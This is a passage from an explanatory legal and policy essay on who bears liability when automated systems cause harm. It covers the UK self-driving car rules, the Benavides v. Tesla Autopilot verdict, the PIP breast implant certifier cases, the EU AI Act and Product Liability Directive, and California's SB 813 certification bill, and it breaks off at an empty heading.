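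The motorcyclist's position probably changes less. If the car was still driving itself when it braked, the insurer has to pay without proof of fault. If the feature had switched off, he would have to prove that Priya was negligent, which should be easy. Her compulsory insurance would then cover his injuries. The insurer would have a weaker claim against the manufacturer, though, because the car stopped as it was supposed to.

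Priya's legal position would be different if the car had carried on at 70 miles per hour and hit him. The authorisation requires the car to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, so she would regain her immunity if the accident resulted from a breach of that requirement. She would need to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

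### How safe is safe enough?

The government can't authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), published in June, put a draft of ten principles out for consultation until 9 September. For example, self-driving cars should obey traffic laws, anticipate hazards, take particular care around vulnerable road users and drive themselves only within the limits of their design.

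Parliament has already decided that the principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The department proposes to require no more than this minimum. This is a higher standard than the average driver meets, because the average driver is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk. But when an earlier government proposed the same standard, 39% of respondents opposed it and 56% supported it.

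Some critics think the standard is too low for machines that never get tired. The department itself cites research by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles than with human drivers. The research covered only one company's cars on American roads, so other developers may not do as well in Britain. Companies that oppose a higher standard say that nobody has defined one that regulators could measure, and that it would conflict with planned international rules. It might also delay cars that are already safer than most drivers.

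The Law Commissions heard the same disagreement. Some people told them that cars only 5% to 10% safer than human drivers would save lives immediately and improve with time. Others thought the public would never accept a car that killed someone by driving like a bad human driver, even if such crashes were rare.

Whether a self-driving feature seems safer than human drivers can depend on which human driving it is compared with. Suppose drivers have six serious crashes per 100 million miles across all roads but only two on motorways. A motorway feature with four serious crashes over the same distance would seem safer than the average driver, even though it crashed twice as often as the drivers it replaced. The draft tries to prevent this mistake by requiring comparisons with human drivers to use similar places and conditions.

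One respondent to an earlier call for evidence and one participant in the department's public workshops suggested a numerical target, such as cutting collisions by a fixed percentage. The department rejected this because Britain has too few self-driving cars to test whether they meet it. If careful drivers caused one death in every 200 million miles, for instance, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was no worse. Regulators can test a car's behaviour much sooner, in simulations, on tracks and on public roads.

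That is a good reason to authorise the first cars without waiting for a number, but not to go without one for long, because authorisation also removes the driver's duty to watch the road. If regulators authorise a car that is less safe than they believed, nobody in it has to catch its mistakes. Insurance would compensate the people it hit, but would not prevent the crashes. The Act does require the government to monitor the cars' performance and report on it every year.

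The draft also does not cover how to hand control back to the user safely. The department plans to address that in other rules, which will determine how much time a user like Priya has before she loses her immunity.

### Driver assistance and *Benavides v. Tesla*

The driver's immunity in British law does not protect people who use driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and control a car's speed but requires the driver to watch the road. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no agency had found that a driver could safely look away while using Autopilot.

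On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour and overrode the 45 mph limit that Autopilot applied on that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. She died, and he was seriously injured.

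The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out evidence against both the driver, McGee, and the company. McGee admitted knowing it was his job to watch for stop signs, and that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. In three months of owning the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again.

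Tesla had recorded these strikeouts but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot. Its manual limited the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a two-lane country road. The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian but didn't brake or warn him about them. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car was roughly 46 metres away. At that speed, ten seconds' notice would have given him about 277 metres to respond.

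Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. The same argument had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the claimant was a driver who had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon and Angulo, by contrast, were bystanders. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of the claims against Tesla but let a jury hear the claims over Autopilot's design and warnings. She reasoned that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, Reuters, 2025).

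On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. McGee's share was about $86 million, but he was not a defendant because he had settled a separate lawsuit, as Fortune (2025) reported. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed $243 million in total, almost twice the full compensation, although the jury assigned it only a third of the fault.

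Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Jenkins, 2026, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where its supporters filed briefs in July. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce Tesla's total bill to about $170 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no legal basis for punishing Tesla when the driver was mainly responsible. A Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies like Tesla died in committee in March.

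After the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that its car met or exceeded every industry standard and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that Florida law doesn't allow punitive damages against a manufacturer whose product complies with those standards. This argument resembles the regulatory compliance defence but is weaker, because a product can meet an industry standard without an outside body having examined it and found it safe.

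The claim that no other car would have stopped is a better argument, but it addresses only one of the three alleged defects, the lack of automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The victims' lawyers also said that Tesla should have used a camera to check that drivers were paying attention and should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Since 2017, General Motors had offered a system that did both. The Chamber replies that such features were not standard in 2019. It is less certain whether these features would have made McGee watch the road, since he might have dropped his phone and reached for it in any car.

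Under the British Act, Autopilot as it worked in 2019 could not have passed the self-driving test, because it needed a driver to monitor it. McGee would therefore have had no immunity. The victims could have claimed against his insurer by proving that he was negligent, and British drivers must have unlimited cover for injuries to other people. The Act would also have restricted Tesla's advertising. It reserves certain terms for authorised cars and restricts marketing that could confuse people about whether a car can drive itself. Tesla had said in a video that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself, though there was no evidence that McGee had seen it.

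But the Act does little about the problem of monitoring. The Law Commissions refused to make people supervise a self-driving car because people do this badly. People supervising a very good driver-assistance system have the same difficulty, but the law still holds them fully responsible for the driving. A company whose car could almost pass the test might not apply, because drivers remain responsible for watching the road if the car isn't authorised.

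## European safety marks, from breast implants to the AI Act

In the European Union, the maker of a risky product usually chooses and pays a private company to certify it. The EU's AI Act gives such companies a role in checking AI, so their record with other products matters. In one case, a French manufacturer filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German certifier kept approving its quality controls. After the manufacturer went bankrupt, thousands of women sued the certifier, and French and German courts disagreed about whether it should pay.

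### The CE mark and the notified body

The letters CE on a product are its maker's declaration that it meets EU safety law. For many products, including most toys, nobody else has to confirm this. The maker runs its own tests, keeps the results on file, signs a declaration and prints the mark, a process lawyers call self-assessment.

Higher-risk products need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has judged competent to check them and has reported to the European Commission. Depending on the product, the notified body may test a sample, study the design or audit the maker's quality controls. If it is satisfied, the maker can print the mark with the notified body's four-digit number beside it.

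The number matters to anyone who relies on the product. A hospital sued over a device with a CE mark but no number can't say someone independent had checked the device, because the hospital relied on the maker's word.

EU law requires notified bodies to be independent of the makers they check. But the maker is also the customer and can switch to another notified body next time. The Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA had a similar conflict of interest.

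### Silicone the certifier never saw

In 1997, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), Jean-Claude Mas's breast implant company in the south of France, hired TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company. TÜV approved PIP's quality system that year and renewed the approval three times. In 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design file and certified the design.

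The file specified a medical silicone gel from the supplier Nusil. PIP started using an unauthorised gel in October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. TÜV always announced its visits. Before each one, PIP switched production back to the approved gel and hid every sign of the other, according to *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a ruling by the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court.

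TÜV made 13 checks at PIP between October 1997 and January 2010 without reporting a breach, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. PIP sold almost a million of the implants. French regulators discovered the substitution in March 2010. Health authorities advised women to have the implants removed, because the implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. About 30,000 women in France had them, and more than 18,000 have had them removed.

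TÜV Rheinland says that it was a victim too. In *PIP breast implants* (2023), it explains that it never tested an implant because EU law required it to certify the quality system. French courts convicted Mas of fraud, including fraud against TÜV, and sentenced him to four years in prison.

But PIP had left a clue in its accounts. It deleted its purchases of the unauthorised gel from the computer records, but it didn't falsify its purchases from Nusil. In 2004 it bought no Nusil gel and made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV's auditors visited that November and checked the purchasing department.

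### Nobody else to sue

PIP went into liquidation at the end of March 2010. Its insurance policy covered only harm in France. As Neumann explains in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that this limit did not unlawfully discriminate by nationality. Women in other countries therefore couldn't use the policy.

The surgeons were poor targets for lawsuits because they had no way to know what was in the gel, since cutting open an implant to test it would make it unusable. DW's *TÜV liable in PIP trial* (2013) quotes Mario Ceravolo, who spoke for an association of Italian doctors, as saying "we were tricked by a product that carried the CE label". This is about as strong as a user's defence of reasonable reliance can be. But if the surgeon was careful and the maker is bankrupt, the patient can recover damages only from the certifier.

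Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what EU law required of a notified body. Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) summarises the answer:

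- A notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine the maker's business records.
- If there was evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.
- Its work was meant to protect patients, but national law would decide whether they could claim damages from it.

Under the ruling, TÜV could argue that it had no reason to inspect the manufacturer's business records, and the women could argue that TÜV had missed the warning signs.

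### Germany says no and France says yes

Schmitt lost. The German courts had found that TÜV breached no duty, and the Bundesgerichtshof upheld that result in *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017).

Three years later the same court ruled on a health insurer's claim that TÜV should repay €50,287.15 the insurer had spent on operations for 26 women. A lower court had dismissed the claim on the ground that a notified body could never owe patients damages. The Bundesgerichtshof held that it could, and sent the case back for the lower court to examine what TÜV had done.

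No German claimant succeeded on that basis. TÜV announced in November 2023 that a court had dismissed the last German claim, after more than 240 earlier decisions in its favour, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims. It said the German courts were unanimous that it had fulfilled its duties. This is an overstatement, because the lower court in the insurer's case thought it unnecessary to decide whether TÜV had breached any. TÜV cited the Bundesgerichtshof's 2017 ruling in the announcement, but not its 2020 ruling.

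A French commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, in a case brought by about 1,600 women and several distributors. An appeal court overturned that decision in 2015 (Fox Business, *French court says German company does not have to compensate women*), and in 2018 the Cour de cassation ordered a new trial.

In February 2021, in a separate case, the Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix-en-Provence became the first French appeal court to hold TÜV responsible. It ordered TÜV to pay each claimant €3,000, and more than 13,000 women stood to benefit, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The Paris appeal court also found TÜV at fault that May, but only from September 2006 onward, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The appeal court in Versailles rejected the claims of more than 200 women living in Sweden.

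The Cour de cassation ruled on all three judgments in May 2023. It upheld the finding in the Aix case that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. PIP had bought no approved gel while making 20,000 implants, an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming.

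TÜV had argued that this reasoning was circular, because it had to compare gel purchases with production only if it already had grounds for suspicion, and the only ground for suspicion was the result of that comparison. It also said the comparison was complicated because PIP bought many materials, kept stocks and sometimes cancelled orders. The circularity argument is clever, but the auditors had admitted checking the purchasing records and told investigators that verifying raw material supplies was one of the first steps in an audit. The French view seems better for 2004. Spotting that a factory has bought none of its main ingredient all year doesn't take much accounting, and TÜV could have asked Nusil how much it had delivered.

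However, the Cour de cassation threw out the compensation orders in the Aix case. The appeal court had blamed TÜV for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the audit that should have caught it took place in November 2004. A woman who received her implants in 2003 would have received them even if TÜV had done everything right in 2004. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the Cour de cassation sent the cases to the appeal court in Lyon, including the claims from Sweden and from women excluded by the Paris court's cut-off date. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that Lyon's judgments could also be appealed.

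In the latest rulings, from January and June 2024, French courts confirmed that the certifier could be liable, because surprise inspections or ones prompted by the facts could have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2026, in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*).

### Should the certifier pay when the maker can't?

A maker's bankruptcy is not by itself a good reason to make the certifier pay, though it is the obvious one. The Bundesgerichtshof held that the general risk of a maker's insolvency does not justify a claim against someone else. Many people are harmed by companies that later collapse, and courts don't usually hold another firm liable just because it is solvent.

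The court's better reason was that a certifier liable only to the maker under their contract would have an incentive to be lenient, since it could be sued for being too strict but never for being too lenient. It would also have more protection from lawsuits than a German public agency that approves medicines, because patients can sue such an agency in some circumstances. The US FAA, by contrast, is immune from suit.

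Suppose a certifier has 1,000 clients, one of which is secretly using a material that will do €50 million of harm. A surprise visit costs €10,000 and has a 50% chance of exposing the fraud in time. Visiting every client would cost €10 million and prevent €25 million of harm on average, so the visits are worth making. But a certifier that never has to compensate patients saves €10 million by skipping them, and its clients will probably prefer that. The certifier has a reason to make the visits if a court would hold it liable for skipping them.

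Even a certifier that makes all the visits might miss the fraud. If it had to pay whenever a client went bankrupt, it would face an average bill of €25 million and have to charge each client another €25,000. The 999 honest clients would pay nearly all of it. The certifier would then be selling insurance, which makers could buy directly from an insurer.

A certifier should pay for harm that a careful check would have prevented, whether or not the maker is bankrupt. For other harm, it would be better to require makers to have enough insurance in every country where they sell. EU law now requires medical device makers to have financial cover for their potential liability, and it requires notified bodies to make surprise visits to them at least once every five years.

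The potential size of the bill is still a serious objection to making certifiers pay damages. In February 2023 the appeal court in Aix awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). If 13,000 women received that much, TÜV would owe about €215 million, surely far more than it earned from PIP. Certifiers facing such bills may raise their fees sharply or stop checking the riskiest products. A cap on damages or compulsory insurance could limit the problem, though a low cap would again leave patients without full compensation.

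The Bundesgerichtshof found no sign that the women had relied on TÜV's work, which was invisible to them, when choosing their implants. They had a possible claim because the law was meant to protect patients' health. That reasoning doesn't obviously help a clinic or distributor that lost money by trusting the certificate. French courts have been more generous. A clinic and six distributors took part in the Aix case, and the appeal court held that TÜV must compensate distributors for their losses as well. The Cour de cassation then sent the question of compensation to Lyon.

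### How the AI Act uses the same system

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a CE mark on AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside check, or because it is used in one of eight areas the Act lists. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

| High-risk AI | Who checks it | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
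| AI that is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs a notified body, such as many medical devices | A notified body, as part of the product's usual assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance or infer their emotions | The developer if it fully applies official EU standards or specifications, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
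| AI for the other seven areas, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and migration | The developer | 2 December 2027 |

The EU set these dates by amendment in 2026. The original dates were 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products and 2 August 2026 for the listed areas. Systems already on sale when the rules take effect are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

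A bank that buys credit-scoring software will therefore get a CE mark that the developer awarded to itself. The first row also has a gap. De Graaf and Veldt (2022) noted in *The AI Act and Its Impact on Product Safety, Contracts and Liability* that, under the draft, AI inside a product isn't high-risk on this ground if the law lets the maker assess the product itself. The final Act kept that rule.

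One argument for self-assessment is that few people other than the developers know how to test these systems. De Graaf and Veldt doubted that notified bodies would have the expertise they need. A certificate from an unqualified inspector might do more harm than no certificate, because people would trust it more. But self-assessment also means that no outsider is liable for the finding, so the incentives that the Bundesgerichtshof worried about don't arise.

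Where a notified body does check AI, a developer could repeat PIP's trick more easily. PIP had to change its production line before every visit, while a developer only has to show the auditors one version of a model and sell another. The AI Act lets notified bodies see training and test data, run their own tests and, if other means prove insufficient, examine the model itself. The developer needs a new assessment after any substantial modification, unless it planned the change in advance and the first assessment covered it, much as under the FDA's change control plans. The Act's own audit procedure, which applies to biometric systems, requires periodic audits but not unannounced ones, which looks like a mistake after PIP.

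### What deployers have to do under Article 26

The mark doesn't end the duties of the organisation that uses the system. Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, and the software has a valid CE mark. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the employer to:

- use the software according to its instructions;
- put people in charge of overseeing it who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
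- make sure that the data it feeds in is relevant and representative enough for the purpose, as far as it controls that data;
- monitor how the software works, and if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk, stop using it and tell the developer and the authorities;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using the software to help make decisions about them.

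An employer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If it substantially changes the software, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose, it also takes on the developer's duties.

This division of work is sensible, because the employer can't inspect the training data but can notice that the software has rejected every applicant over 50. British law excuses the person in a self-driving car from this kind of monitoring. The AI Act assumes that someone at the deployer will do it, but how well it is done depends on the people and time the deployer provides.

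### Automation bias in Article 14

The AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

Overseers who are aware of the tendency to over-rely on an AI system may still not resist it, and the experiments give little reason to think that training or instructions will be enough. Botero Arcila argues in *AI Liability in Europe* that holding a human overseer liable creates no useful incentive if the overseer is poorly placed to prevent the harm.

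The rule for identifying people from a distance is more concrete. If a camera system matches a passer-by to a photograph of a suspect, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Two people can make the same mistake, particularly if both see the machine's answer first, but an inspector can at least check whether they verified the match.

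Elsewhere, a lot will depend on how regulators read the word "support" in Article 26. If they take it to include enough time for each case, the Act could reduce complacency, which is worst when people are busy. If they accept a training certificate and a line in the manual as enough, the overseer may do little except take the blame. And if the manual says to verify every output, a deployer that skips one check will have broken Article 26, the same problem as in the AMA's proposal.

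### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has also changed the law on suing makers. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 strict liability law and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the old rules, the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, as Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026) explains for France. The new directive keeps this burden of proof but makes it easier to meet.

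In Europe, software now counts as a product, whether it is built into a machine, downloaded or used over the internet, unless it is free and open-source software developed outside a business. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. The European developer also remains liable for defects that come from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply the updates needed to keep the product safe. This liability continues even after the product has changed from the version that the certifier saw.

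A court must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

1. The maker fails to hand over relevant evidence after a court has ordered it to.
2. The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered.
3. The harm came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

The maker can rebut the presumption. Suppose a European hospital uses AI to find tumours on chest X-rays, and safety law requires the developer to test it on images from every type of machine it is sold for. The developer never tested it on portable machines, and it misses a tumour on an image from one. A defect would otherwise be hard to prove, because even a good tool misses some tumours. Now the patient can establish a defect by proving that the developer skipped the required test, unless the developer shows that the tool was safe enough anyway.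 The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

This part of the directive will have a limited effect on AI at first. The AI Act's requirements for hiring or biometric systems won't apply until December 2027, so for almost a year after the directive takes effect, a claimant won't be able to point to a breach of them. Medical software, however, already has to meet the rules for medical devices.

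Complying with safety requirements helps the maker much less than breaching them hurts it. A court takes these requirements into account when it decides whether a product was defective, but a CE mark doesn't create a presumption that the product was safe. The maker has a complete defence only if the defect was due to compliance with legal requirements. For example, if a law required every X-ray tool to compress its images, and the compression hid the tumour, the developer would not be liable. If the law only set a minimum image quality and the developer chose to go no higher, the defence should fail because the law left it free to do better, which is Geistfeld's principle again.

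The directive would have done little for the women with PIP implants. It adds online platforms and companies that store and ship goods for sellers to the businesses an injured person can sue in some cases, but it doesn't add notified bodies, so claims against them still depend on national law. It allows member states to set up compensation schemes for people injured by an insolvent manufacturer's products, but doesn't require them to.

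### Deployers and ordinary negligence

The directive doesn't make the hospital liable either, unless the hospital substantially modifies the tool. It also doesn't compensate an applicant rejected by biased software, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, was meant to cover such cases. Botero Arcila explains that it would have applied to claims against users as well as makers, including claims over fundamental rights. People harmed by high-risk AI could have asked for relevant evidence, and courts could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the damage. After member states failed to agree on the proposal, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it, and did so later that year.

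Losing the proposal matters less for doctors who follow bad advice from an AI, because the proposal left out cases in which the AI only informed a human who then made the decision. Botero Arcila wanted it extended to all combinations of humans and AI. It would have mattered more where the software acts alone or the harm is discrimination.

People who want to sue a deployer now have to rely on national law, which differs between the 27 member states. A patient will usually have to prove that the hospital was careless and that the carelessness harmed her. The hospital can cite the CE mark as evidence that it was reasonable to buy the tool, and she can cite Article 26 if nobody was monitoring the tool. A German court would ask whether Article 26 is meant to protect individuals like her, the test the Bundesgerichtshof applied to the rules for notified bodies. She has a decent argument that it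 is, because the AI Act aims to protect health and safety, but no court has settled the question.

Her biggest problem may be getting evidence. The tool's logs could show whether it flagged the tumour and whether anyone looked at the result, but the AI Act only requires the hospital to keep them for six months. If another hospital finds the tumour a year later, the first may have lawfully deleted the logs, unless other rules on medical records required it to keep them longer.

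## California's plan to shield certified AI, and what became of it

In Europe, a hospital can cite a CE mark as evidence that it was reasonable to buy an AI tool. In March 2025, California's Senate Bill 813, by the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, proposed going further by giving hospitals a complete defence to most injury claims if a private body had certified the tool. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law with that number in September 2026, but legislators had removed the defence by then.

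### A complete defence for everyone

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. McNerney replaced all of it on 26 March (bill texts in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the new text, California's attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) to certify AI models and applications. Later versions renamed them independent verification organisations (IVOs).

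Each MRO would write its own plan for testing AI systems and judging whether their developers had taken enough care. The attorney general would assess the applicant's plan, staff and independence from the AI industry, but could not change the plan. Developers wouldn't have to seek certification. If an MRO had certified a system at the time of the injury, the developer would have "an affirmative defense to liability" in a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

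*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis for a hearing that April, concluded that the defence as worded would protect deployers and end users as well as developers, even if they were negligent. In its example, a company buys certified driving software for its fleet, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on public streets anyway, and a pedestrian dies. Under the bill, the family could not hold either the company or the developer liable. The state could take away the MRO's designation, but that would not compensate the family.

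The family might not have been able to sue the MRO either. SB 813's defence applied to claims over injuries caused by certified AI, and the MRO's lawyers could have argued that these included claims of careless certification. The MRO might then have relied on a certificate it should never have issued. French courts, by contrast, let women with PIP implants sue the certifier after the manufacturer went bankrupt.

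The committee's staff also argued that deployers would gain by not looking for dangers in certified systems. A fleet operator that tested the software, found a fault and kept using it would be easier to accuse of intentional misconduct than one that never looked. The staff's example slightly weakens this point, because the company in it knew about the problems and was still immune. Knowingly taking a risk is usually recklessness, which the bill did not exclude from immunity. But a cautious lawyer might still advise the company not to create evidence against itself. The MRO would not have made up for the missing checks, because it would have examined the software but not whether the fleet operator kept its sensors clean or took cars off the road after complaints.

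### Why supporters wanted a reward

Fathom, an AI nonprofit, sponsored the bill, which in California means it promoted the idea and lobbied for it. Supporters argued that AI changes too quickly for legislators to write technical rules into a statute, and that expert bodies could keep revising their standards under state supervision. The standards would be voluntary, but companies that met them would be eligible for "certain legal protections", according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*. Fathom's cofounder Andrew Freedman said certification would also give developers a competitive advantage.

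Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was then a fellow at Fathom, made the case at greater length in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues against giving the job to a single government regulator because AI companies might gain too much influence over it, and so might lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose work AI threatens. Those workers could lobby it to require, for instance, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their own work. Agencies also tend to adopt new technology late and depend on legislators for money. Ball says Congress has underfunded the federal bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, for example, even though both parties support its work.

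He would instead let the government authorise several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. A developer that disliked all of them could stay under existing law.

Ball wants AI developers to meet a heightened standard of care because he thinks punishing the people who misuse AI is not enough. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to investigate each one, whereas the developer might be able to stop them all. In return for meeting the standard, developers would be protected from tort claims (civil claims for injury or loss) over their customers' misuse.

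Ball's proposal offers a much narrower shield than SB 813's first version. If a fraudster used a certified model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could not sue the developer over that misuse. But a careless deployer would get no protection, and the proposal excludes self-driving cars altogether. The committee's fleet example is therefore a good objection to the bill but not to Ball's proposal.

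### What the reward could buy

A voluntary scheme might need to reward developers for taking part because they don't bear all the harm their systems cause. Suppose a model causes $10 million of harm a year on average. Certification would cost its developer $3 million a year and halve the harm, so it would be worthwhile overall. But if injured people recover only half of their losses, certification reduces the developer's expected liability from $5 million to $2.5 million a year. That saving is less than the cost of certification, so the developer has no financial reason to certify the model.

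Under the March 2025 bill, certification would have removed the developer's entire $5 million liability. The developer would come out $2 million ahead by getting certified, and the harm would fall from $10 million to $5 million. Injured people as a group would be no worse off, because without certification they would recover only half of the $10 million, leaving the same $5 million uncompensated. But some individuals who would otherwise have won compensation would get nothing.

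The drawback is that immunity weakens a developer's incentive to reduce harm after certification. Suppose the developer discovers a $500,000 fix that would prevent another $2 million of harm. If it were liable for half of that harm, it would make the fix to save $1 million in damages. An immune developer would save nothing, so it has no financial reason to make the fix unless its certifier insists.

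The result also depends on how good the certifier is. If its standard reduced the harm by only a tenth, the developer would get the same immunity, while injured people would suffer $9 million of harm and recover nothing.

### The opponents' case

The committee's staff worried about that last possibility and warned that MROs would compete for clients by lowering their standards. Ball expects competition to improve oversight, as it improves many other services, and his proposal includes safeguards against MROs lowering their standards.

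Who is right depends largely on what developers want from a certifier. A developer that still has to pay for accidents has a reason to choose a certifier that finds faults, but if a certificate ends its liability, its best choice is whichever certificate is cheapest and easiest to get. The affirmative defence would therefore have made competition between certifiers much more dangerous.

The bill let the attorney general revoke an MRO's designation if a system it had certified caused significant harm. Revocation would presumably have ended the protection of all the MRO's clients, so they would have had a reason to avoid lax MROs. But an attorney general might hesitate to expose dozens of companies to lawsuits because of one company's accident. The committee's staff also doubted that the attorney general's office could monitor MROs continuously, and noted that each MRO would audit its own independence.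 A coalition of children's and technology-accountability groups pointed out that the attorney general had to designate at least one MRO, apparently even if no applicant was good enough.

Fathom hoped to become a certifier, and told the committee that it was among only a handful of organisations likely to qualify. A group can sincerely support a policy that would bring it work. But Fathom's estimate is a problem for the argument about competition, because a market with so few certifiers would give developers little choice and make it hard for the state to dismiss any one certifier.

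Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, thought the shield was unnecessary because a company could already argue in court that it had taken due care by meeting an MRO's standard. That argument would help the company if the standard was good, and the group thought injured people should not lose their rights because of a poor one. This convincingly answers the liability part of the bill, but it doesn't explain why a developer would volunteer for certification.

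Some of the businesses that the bill would have protected opposed it too. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and that the attorney general's office lacked the right expertise. TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred established standards bodies. Both thought industry would have too little say. Their opposition makes sense, because a legal shield doesn't help a company much if it can't tell how to qualify for it.

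### A presumption that was easy to overcome

At the committee's April hearing, McNerney agreed to remove the affirmative defence, and the committee approved the bill by ten votes to none. The amended text replaced the defence with "a rebuttable presumption that the developer exercised reasonable care" if an MRO had certified the system at the time of the injury. The presumption applied only in lawsuits against developers, so the fleet operator would have lost its protection.

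The developer would also have had little protection, because an injured person could overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". The text did not require this evidence to outweigh the certificate. The presumption resembles what California law calls a presumption affecting the burden of producing evidence, which disappears once the other side offers evidence that could support the opposite finding. The jury then decides the question without the presumption.

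In the fleet example, one email showing that the developer's engineers knew about a braking fault and released the software anyway would probably have been enough to rebut the presumption. The family would have needed evidence like that to prove negligence even without the presumption. The presumption also covered only reasonable care, so it would not have blocked a strict product liability claim.

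A weak presumption does little harm to injured people, but it also gives developers little reason to seek certification. Suppose it defeated one in ten of the claims that would otherwise succeed in the earlier example. Certification would then reduce the developer's expected bill from $5 million to $2.25 million. That saving of $2.75 million is less than the $3 million cost, so the developer would not get certified.

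The April amendments also clarified that MROs would certify particular models and applications, not companies. Ball had argued for overseeing the whole company, partly because developers change their models almost weekly. Certifying a model is more useful to someone who relies on it, since a hospital, for example, wants to know about the tool it bought, not the developer's habits. But the certificate only helps if it covers the version in use, and each MRO would have decided for itself which updates required a new certificate.

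### The 2026 rewrites

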